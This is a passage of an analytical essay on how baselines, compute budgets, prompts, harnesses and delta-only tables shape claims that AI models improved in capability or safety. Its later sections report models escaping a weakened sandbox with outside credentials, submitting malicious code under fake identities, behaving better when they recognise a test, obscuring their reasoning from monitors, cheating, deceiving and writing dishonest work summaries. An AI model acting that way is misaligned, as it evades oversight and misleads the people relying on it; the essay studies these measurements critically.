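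Six of the nine studies were audits by sceptics, so 53 in 123 is not an estimate for the whole literature. Most of the 53 wins were small enough to be noise. The other 70 are not all proven either, because the combined answers may have used fewer tokens than the team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one model and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked facts. The single model was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, where no system could reason usefully. Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single model can see, and M is the messages that team members write from C, then

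I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises.

The inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models overlook or misread things in a long text. When Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked in steps did better than the single model. The strongest model in their main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did better in debate than alone on one of the two benchmarks. However, asking the single model to analyse the question first removed much of that difference.

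Some teams show large gains even when computation is controlled. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Relative to the single agent, team scores ranged from 80.8% higher on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% lower on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. The paper also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks.

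Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this 45% rule on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. They capped the multi-agent team's output tokens based on the single agent's usage. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task area and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

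The team was not very good, however. Its planner had no access to the tool descriptions, and about three quarters of its instructions to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had a fix ready but didn't rerun the experiment with it. Their results are stronger evidence against this design than against teams in general.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, found a similar lack of benefit with a small model on 134 simulated household tasks. They gave a three-part team and a single agent the same number of calls for improving their prompts. During the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task but scored 76.9% compared with the single agent's 75.4%, a difference of two tasks.

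"Equal budget" means something different in each of these experiments. Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, Yang and Shi limited output tokens, and Dylan and colleagues counted calls. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same prompt several times. Such a limit would suit a customer who pays for every token better than a researcher who wants to know whether teamwork improves the reasoning.

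### Heavier computation as a product

Developers can reasonably reply that extra computation is part of what they sell. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents to work on a problem. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Heavy scored 44.4% on that exam, a test of academic knowledge. Ordinary Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools, and the best rival, a Gemini model, scored 26.9% with tools. Buyers of Heavy want to know its score, so it would be odd to make xAI omit it. But 5.8 points of Heavy's 17.5-point lead over Gemini come from its improvement over ordinary Grok 4.

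This defence works only for a configuration that people can buy, which excludes the December version of o3 because OpenAI never offered that level of computation in the released product. Even for a real product, it justifies showing how the scores of both the baseline and the new model rise with cost, not comparing a single expensive run with a single cheap one.

Tran and Kiela's averages show how much a single pair of scores can mislead.

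| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | −3.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | −0.6 |

A developer selling a debate system could report only the first row, and a critic only the second. Comparing debate at 10,000 tokens with the single model at 100 would give debate a 13-point lead. Publishing the whole table lets readers find the row that fits their budget. Developers should also publish token counts and the number of attempts, because prices change. ARC Prize has had to recalculate the cost of its o3 runs twice.

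Running every rival at many settings takes a lot of computation, but a single comparison can still be informative, depending on which system had more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that anyone claiming a gain should give the baseline at least as much computation as the new system. xAI's AIME comparison fails this test, because Grok 3 had 64 attempts at each question and o3-mini had one. Passing the test establishes a lead only over the baseline as it was run, because more computation doesn't always help, as the voting example shows. To show that there is no gain, it is enough for a baseline with no more computation to do as well.

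## Unequal prompts and test software

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. Google's table listed a score of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 got its score with a prompt containing five worked examples, while Gemini wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. Google labelled both methods in the table, and its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also compared the two models using the same methods.

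| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| 32 reasoned answers for both | 90.0 | 87.3 | 2.7 |
| Five examples for both | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |

With the same method for both models, Gemini was either 2.7 points ahead or 2.7 points behind.

Most of Gemini's improvement came from how Google chose the final answer, and little came from the number of answers. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google took the most common one, and otherwise it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. According to the report's appendix, a simple vote raised Gemini only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the fallback rule added the other 5 points. GPT-4's whole increase, from 84.2% to 87.3%, came from the simple vote. The procedure suited Google's own model particularly well. Google tuned the rule's threshold for GPT-4 too, but it had little reason to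 look for a procedure that suited GPT-4 equally well.

### What the prompt decides

Worked examples can help one model more than another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and changed only one option in the test software. With the ordinary option, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks and the smaller Haiku 4.5 solved 10. With the option that adds worked examples, the gap grew from one task to three. Fifteen tasks are too few to establish the effect, but a developer who gave examples only to the model that benefits from them would report too large a gain. Examples can also give away answers. The same paper cites a finding that τ-bench's official examples for airline tasks overlap with its test questions.

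Extra instructions and processing steps can lower a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that they reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 37.8 points compared with asking the same model directly. If only the baseline were tested this way, the new model could appear far better even if both were equally accurate under the same conditions.

The required answer format also affects the score, as Lyu showed with models that had lost 82% of their apparent gain when a more tolerant program scored their answers. Lyu defined

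format gain = gain under the public scoring program − gain under the tolerant program.

In one pair, a model answered 500 science questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Two public programs that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points, while the tolerant program measured 9.8, so the format gain was 20.8. A third public program measured a gain of 1.0 point, and a fourth measured a loss of 1.8. Even the tolerant program overstated the improvement, because it missed some of the answers the model gave before this training. Across 112 combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the highest and lowest reported gains differed by a median of 15 points.

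The cause was where the models put their answers. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the untrained models boxed 26.6% of their readable answers and the trained ones 58.3%. To check whether the untrained models were running out of space before they reached the box, Lyu looked at questions where neither model hit the length limit. The difference there was larger, at 34.7% against 81.9%. The tolerant program found an answer about equally often for both, in 87% and 88% of cases. The language models that read the answers as a second check weren't shown which model had written each answer or which option was correct.

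The share depends on the prompt. It was 86% with a prompt that didn't request a format and 79% with one that asked for a box. In a pilot, a differently worded request lowered it to 31% for one pair on one test, because the untrained model often gave no readable answer. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% on that pair would limit the finding to models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

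Learning the format helps anyone whose software reads the box. Such gains are usually presented as evidence that practice in mathematics improved a model's answers in other subjects, but learning the format is poor evidence of that. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 results of this type, at least 13 of which came from programs that extract answers from text. It is unknown how much of those gains came from learning the format, but the developers could find out by rescoring the stored answers.

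### What the harness decides

When a model carries out a task in many steps, far more of the choices are built into the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent.

One choice is which tools to give the model. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, and the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. This probably matters less than it sounds, at least for strong models. When Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. Internet access can matter more. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve in 71% of their attempts. Liu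 and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If a new model had web access and the baseline didn't, the reported gain would include answers the new model had looked up.

Models must also call tools in the format the harness requires. *RoadmapBench* (2026) compared OpenHands, which takes one clearly labelled action at a time, with Terminus 2, which takes several commands in one structured message. Most models scored higher in OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 7.9 points, but Qwen3.6-Plus scored 4.3 points higher in Terminus 2. A comparison that runs both models in the same harness can therefore still be unfair if the developer picks the harness that suits its own model.

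During a long task, the conversation can become longer than the model can read at once. Two of the test harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, then shorten the history, while a third, mini-SWE-agent, stops. In one run, this stopped 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, though mostly on tasks the model also failed in the other harnesses. A limit on the length of each reply seems to have caused more failures. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't. On a larger set of 445 tasks, 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode ended because a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. Its score there was 8 to 9 points below its scores in the other two harnesses. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, its successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which also suggests that the limit lowered its score, but the increase could be due to chance.

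Time limits penalise slow servers as well as slow models, so a baseline can lose points because of where it ran. The effect can be small. In one of Liu and Han's runs, nine OpenCode attempts ran out of time after 96 minutes, while Claude Code was allowed ten hours. Giving OpenCode the same ten hours changed its total by one task.

Some harnesses let a model recover from mistakes. According to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Terminus 2 warns the model and prompts it again when a reply isn't in the required format. Without that retry, a misplaced bracket might make the model fail a whole task, and a baseline model that had never been trained on the format would be affected most.

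Testers also have to decide how to score attempts in which the test software crashes. Liu and Han exclude them, so Qwen3.8-27B's 19 successes in one run count as 19 out of 43, or 44.2%. Counting the two crashes as failures would give 19 out of 45, or 42.2%. A developer who excluded two such crashes for the new model but counted them as failures for the baseline would add 2 percentage points to the reported improvement. Liu and Han rightly count attempts that reach a limit like any others, since a user would also be left without a result.

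### One model in several harnesses

Estimates of how much prompts and test software affect scores vary widely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, the same model's scores in different harnesses spanned a median of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 for different models in the same harness. But entrants chose their own harnesses and submitted at different times, and even repeat entries of the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points.

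Controlled experiments mostly find smaller effects from harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated a gap of 45 points between the best and worst of eight models and 9 points between the best and worst of four harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effect of each harness was within 0.7 points of zero, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests office tasks, found more variation. Each model's score varied by 3.5 to 15.4 points across five harnesses.

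Some of this variation is noise. Liu and Han reran unchanged combinations of model and harness and found that, on the hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as switching harness. Switching model changed 26%. On the larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored within 0.2 points in all three harnesses in the first run, but two harnesses differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points in the second. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect. Some combinations of model and harness do show larger effects. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, although OpenCode had lowered Qwen's score. Similarly, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two of the three models barely changed between harnesses, but the third, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of them.

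These effects look small next to the gap between a strong and a weak model, but they can change the order in launch tables, which compare models with similar scores. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points, and for Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, leading by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while its own score varied by 6.6 points. Five models came second in those six harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences in ranking are probably due to chance.

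Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. On one coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved to Claude Code. But the claim covers only models of comparable ability, which have similar scores almost by definition. The results therefore give good reason to distrust a small lead in a table that mixes harnesses, but much weaker reason to think that better harnesses matter more than better models.

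Older and weaker models tend to depend more on the harness, which inflates gains over an old baseline. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2%. In their developers' own harnesses, they scored 63.7% and 76.2%. Gemini's lead falls from 21.4 points to 12.5 when each model uses its developer's harness. Comparing Gemini in Google's harness with Claude in mini-SWE-agent would give a lead of 23.4 points, nearly twice the lead when both use their developers' harnesses.

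### A developer's score and an independent rerun

In September 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash with a score of 89.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The score was the highest in Google's table, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) called it "the single most consequential number in the launch". Vals AI, a testing company, ran the model in Terminus 2 and got 81.3%, which put it eighth. The table in this section compares all six models in Google's announcement, using the transcription in Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026).

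| Model | Google's table | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4 | 81.3 | −8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 84.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 85.8 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4 | 77.5 | −9.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 77.5 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4 | 74.5 | −5.9 |

Every model scored lower in Vals AI's runs, but Flash lost more than its two closest rivals. Its lead of 0.3 points over Opus 5 became a deficit of 3.4, and its lead of 0.6 over Sol became a deficit of 4.5. Its gain over Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed, at 3.6 points in Google's table and 3.7 in Vals AI's. Google's claim of an improvement over the previous model therefore holds up much better than Flash's place at the top of Google's table.

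Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports a larger improvement, with scores of 90.8% and 81.6% for the two models. The gain of 9.2 points is about two and a half times the gain in the launch table or the rerun. The guide does not state the test conditions.

It is unclear why Google's and Vals AI's scores differ by 8 points. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google launched in May with methodology notes that linked to the Terminus 2 leaderboard. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026) reports Google's score for that model as 76.2%, and Vals AI got 74.2%. A change of harness since then could explain the larger gap. Time limits could also contribute, because Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, describes a model that takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly.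 But Opus 5 took longer per task in Vals AI's runs and lost less, so time limits are a weak explanation on their own.

Independent reruns can also be wrong. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the test, publishes its own verified results. Its Terminus 2 scores are within 2.7 points of Vals AI's for all five models that both tested, so the 81.3% for Flash is credible as a Terminus 2 score. The two differ widely on developers' own harnesses. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 83.4% in Terminal-Bench's run and 57.3% in Vals AI's. Vals AI also lists Gemini 4 Argon at 57.7%, far below Flash, which Argon had beaten by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Vals AI explains neither result. For GPT-5.5, the lower score is probably the less accurate one.

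### One harness for everyone, or each model's own

Developers often train a model to work in their own harness, so testing it in a neutral one may measure how well it handles unfamiliar software. On *SWE-Test* (2026), where models must find inputs that expose vulnerabilities, Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.0% in Terminus 2, a neutral harness, and 13.3% in its developer's harness. Kimi-K2.6 went from 3.7% to 16.7%. From the neutral results alone, Qwen would appear unable to do the task.

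Letting each model use its best harness avoids this but rewards engineering effort, and the new model's developer usually puts more work into its harness than anyone puts into the baseline's. The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can also affect scores. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A developer who connected its own harness carefully and a rival's carelessly could produce a large lead, even unintentionally.

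The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether a new model is an improvement. These results are from Terminal-Bench's own runs of version 2.1, with margins of error of ±2 to 3 points.

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
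| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 | −8.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.4 points higher than its predecessor in Google's harness and 4.1 points lower in Terminus 2. Neither difference is much larger than the noise, but by choosing the harness, a developer could report a gain or a critic could report a loss. The table also shows that a developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model.

Testing models in a common harness helps someone choosing a model to build into their own software, if the harness resembles theirs. It also leaves fewer settings for a developer to adjust in its own favour. Testing each model in its developer's own harness helps a customer choosing between finished products, such as Codex and Claude Code. Terminal-Bench 3.0 uses developers' own harnesses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it runs GLM 5.2, from another developer, in Claude Code. GLM's score of 5.1%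 may understate what it could do in a harness designed for it. Epoch AI reports results for each combination of model and harness, partly because some harnesses adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that testers can't control. These results are accurate, but readers can't tell from them how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the harness.

Reporting both is better than reporting either alone. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as valid but also propose testing every model in every harness, which shows how often the ranking changes. How much this adds depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well different harnesses agree in ranking the same models, with results from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in a shared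 harness, their own harnesses and an open one, so one harness would have been enough to rank them.

To test a claim about a single new model, the developer can skip the full grid and compare the model with the baseline in two ways, first with both in a common harness and then with each in its best available harness. Each run should be repeated at least once, as Liu and Han advise. If the gain is similar in both comparisons, the choice of harness didn't cause it. Vals AI's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 cost about $1.02 per task, so five attempts at all 89 tasks in a second harness would cost around $450.

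## Claims that a model has become safer

Safety claims depend on a baseline as much as capability claims do. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The table compares this rate with those of two earlier Claude models.

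| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Mythos 5.2's rate | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 3.1% | 35.9 | 92% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 | 6% |

An organisation that still uses Mythos 5, released in June, would get the whole 92% reduction by upgrading to Mythos 5.2. It could have got nearly all of it from Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks before Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 was also an easy baseline to beat, because it had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during a July evaluation (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). The usual baseline would be Mythos 5.1, released in September.

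The 0.2-point difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. If Anthropic had run 1,000 independent scenarios on each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, four times the difference. Roughly 60,000 scenarios per model would be needed for a 95% confidence interval around 0.2 points to exclude zero. The drop from 39% would be clear with only 100 scenarios per model.

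Pogorelec's headline claims both better bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking. For bug hunting, the article compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 running without safeguards. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. But sandbox-breaking hardly changed from Opus 5.5, so the second claim depends on a comparison with an older baseline, Mythos 5. Using Mythos 5 throughout would probably have supported both claims, since Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, names no baseline in the headline or the summary.

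### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than in ordinary use, which would lower the measured rate of bad behaviour. Mythos 5.2's outputs more often raised the possibility of a test than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Suppose a model never breaks out when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so at a rate r. If it recognises a share a of the scenarios, testers will measure

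measured rate = r(1 − a).

If two models both have r = 6%, but the older one recognises 10% of the scenarios as tests and the newer one 50%, the testers will measure 5.4% and 3.0%. They would report a 44% reduction, although the two models are equally likely to break out in real use. Nobody knows how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% is due to recognition. Recognition alone could explain it only if Mythos 5.2 recognised at least 92% of the scenarios and behaved well in all of those scenarios.

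Counting the suspicions a model voices gives only a rough idea of how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The system card for Mythos 5.1 adds that the model is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. One partial check is to suppress the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and run the scenarios again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

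### Tables that give only the change

Some developers publish the difference between two safety scores without publishing either score. Google does this in its Gemini model cards. For example, it reports the results of its automated safety tests for Gemini 3.8 Flash as percentage-point changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Test | Change | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to text | −0.4 | Better |
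| Unsafe answers across several languages | +5.4 | Worse |
| Unsafe answers about images | 0.0 | Unchanged |
| Objective tone | +0.2 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Worse |

Google DeepMind describes the multilingual change, a rise of 5.4 percentage points in unsafe answers, as a slight regression. If 3.7 Flash gave unsafe answers to 2% of the multilingual prompts, the new model does so for 7.4%, which is 3.7 times as often. If the old rate was 40%, the new one is 45.4%, an increase of about a seventh. "Slight" fits the second case much better than the first, but readers can't tell from the table which is closer to the truth. The card also describes unjustified refusals as low without giving their rate.

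The baseline itself is slightly uncertain. The column heading lists Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a footnote describes the tone score as a comparison with the older Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote may be left over from an earlier card.

Google staff reviewed the flagged answers and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. A separate team of human testers found content safety similar to or better than that of 3.7 Flash. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but false alarms also affect the old model's score, so they would explain a 5.4-point increase only if the new model triggered more of them.

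The changes reported in Google's successive model cards can't be added up to show a long-term trend. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash by 4.1 points on text and 9.6 on images. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro did better than 2.5 Pro by 10.4 points on text and worse by 3.1 on images. These changes and those for 3.8 Flash span different product lines, with releases missing in between. Google also warns that it has improved the tests, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

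The warning would matter even for consecutive releases of one product. Write r(i, j) for the rate of release i on version j of the test. If the developer updates the test for every release, the first two cards report

[r(1, 1) − r(0, 1)] + [r(2, 2) − r(1, 2)].

The terms for release 1 cancel only if that release gets the same rate on both versions of the test. Otherwise the sum includes the difference between the tests as well as the difference between the models.

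Anthropic's system cards contain many actual rates, but their summaries often describe safety only in relation to other models.

| New model | Compared with | Summary of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Comparably low rate of misaligned behaviour, with some increases |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Better on most measures of alignment |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Less misaligned behaviour |
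| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Slightly more misaligned behaviour |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Broadly comparable on standard safeguard tests |

Misaligned behaviour here means acting against the intentions of the user or developer, for example by deceiving them. A reader can't add up these phrases, and the rows don't all refer to the same tests. The two rows for Mythos 5.1 come from one sentence, in which Anthropic reports both an improvement and a regression. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone.

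A relative improvement can also coincide with a higher overall risk. In the card that reported Mythos 5.1's improvement over Mythos 5, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also judged that Sonnet 5 posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, although it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so it can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often.

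### Small regressions that accumulate

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of test prompts. The rate rises by 1.5 points with each of the next five releases, and each model card reports only the change from the previous release. By the fifth release, the rate has risen 7.5 points to 11.5%, nearly triple the original, but no card reports an increase of more than 1.5 points.

Testing each change separately for statistical significance can make a gradual decline harder to notice. Suppose a model regresses by 1.5 points in each of five successive releases, and each reported change has a standard error of 1 point. The developer can honestly report no significant change five times in a row. If each card uses fresh runs of both models, the sum of the five changes has a standard error of √5, or about 2.2 points. The total decline of 7.5 points is then 3.4 standard errors from zero, which is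 clearly significant even though none of the five individual changes was.

Nothing published about Gemini or Claude shows that either has declined in this way. Safety scores go down as well as up, and Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point improvement on text is far larger than most of the regressions. But readers could not detect such a decline from a table that gives only changes. A developer could make it visible by publishing the actual rates or, if the test keeps changing, by rerunning the same older model on every new version. In the example, running the first model on the fifth test would show the 7.5-point decline directly.

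*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessments of dangerous abilities. Each model is moderately more capable than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz asks what result would have triggered the biology threshold, and doubts that the method will catch a sudden change in advance. Mowshowitz still agrees with Anthropic's decision on that threshold for Mythos 5.2 and thinks most such decisions are good.

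### Checking for regressions

Comparing a model with its predecessor reveals losses in safety as well as in ability. Google's table showed the multilingual regression, and even a flawed test may detect such a change if both models get the same prompts and the same grader.

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it compared the model with Opus 5 by topic. In long conversations, the new model handled questions about biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, it was slightly less likely to give a harmless response, mainly when asked about illegal substances. Engineers would have learned much less about what to fix from an average over all topics.

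Developers also have a reasonable argument for not emphasising absolute rates. Safety testers usually pick difficult prompts, so a model that fails on 5% of them may fail on only a tiny fraction of ordinary requests. A newspaper could easily report the 5% as the risk to an average user. Changes in the failure rate are harder to misread this way, and they may be all an engineer needs to decide whether an update is ready.

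However, a public safety report also has to show how safe the model is. Publishing only the change gives the engineer what they need, but other readers can't judge from it whether a regression is serious. The report can print the two rates beside the change, and a short description of the prompts would reduce the risk of misreading.

### Fewer errors and less deception

A percentage reduction in errors also doesn't show the original error rate. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that the model's answers in thinking mode were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of o3, its previous reasoning model. This is a useful example because OpenAI also published the error rates. The system card gives these results for prompts representative of ChatGPT use, with web browsing available.

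| Measure and comparison | Older model | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a major error, o3 to thinking mode | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Individual claims with any error, o3 to thinking mode | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Answers with a major error, GPT-4o to standard mode | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% |
| Individual claims with any error, GPT-4o to standard mode | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% |

The reduction in errors ranges from 26% to 78%, depending on what OpenAI counted and which models it compared. In both comparisons, the reduction is larger when counting answers that contain a major error than when counting incorrect claims. Both measures are valid, because someone who relies on a whole answer cares whether it contains a major error, while someone who checks claims one by one would care more about the error rate per claim.

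o3 was also an easier baseline than its position as the newer, reasoning model suggests. It made major errors in slightly more of its answers than GPT-4o did. On another of OpenAI's tests, which asks questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. Part of the improvement over o3 may therefore be a recovery from an unusually inaccurate model. GPT-5's error rate of 4.8% is impressive whatever the history, which is a good reason to lead with the rate.

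The measured drop in deception from o3 to GPT-5 depended heavily on the choice of prompts. When OpenAI removed the pictures from questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, a reduction of 90%. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, a reduction of 56%. A claim of "90% less deception" would be accurate for the questions with missing pictures but would greatly overstate the improvement in ordinary conversations.

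Instructions to the model can also affect the size of an improvement. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers cheating on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. Mythos Preview cheated at a rate of 3.8% with prompts that told it not to, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6, a reduction of 88% or 82%. The summary is unclear about whether the older models had the same prompts. If they didn't, some of the reduction comes from the instruction, and a user of Opus 4.6 might get that part of the reduction by adding a sentence to the prompt.

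Using a lower-tier model as the baseline can make the reduction look even larger. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 gives dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, and calls this an order-of-magnitude gain. For coding scores, however, the article compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger and more recent than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8's rate of dishonest summaries would be a much better baseline for judging what Opus 4.8 users would gain by switching to Fable 5.

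A reduction in refusals is even harder to interpret, because blocking fewer requests can make a model more useful or less safe. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two categories cover all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. But the percentages don't show how often users were affected. If Fable 5.1 blocked 2% of requests, an additional 1.1% of all requests now get through, but if it blocked 0.1%, the increase is only about one request in 1,800.

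Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. To check this, a reader would need to know what share of harmless requests each version blocks and what share of harmful requests it lets through. Of the models that Anthropic evaluated without its extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of the change. Similarly, a program that refuses every request would produce no harmful answers, but it would also block every harmless request.

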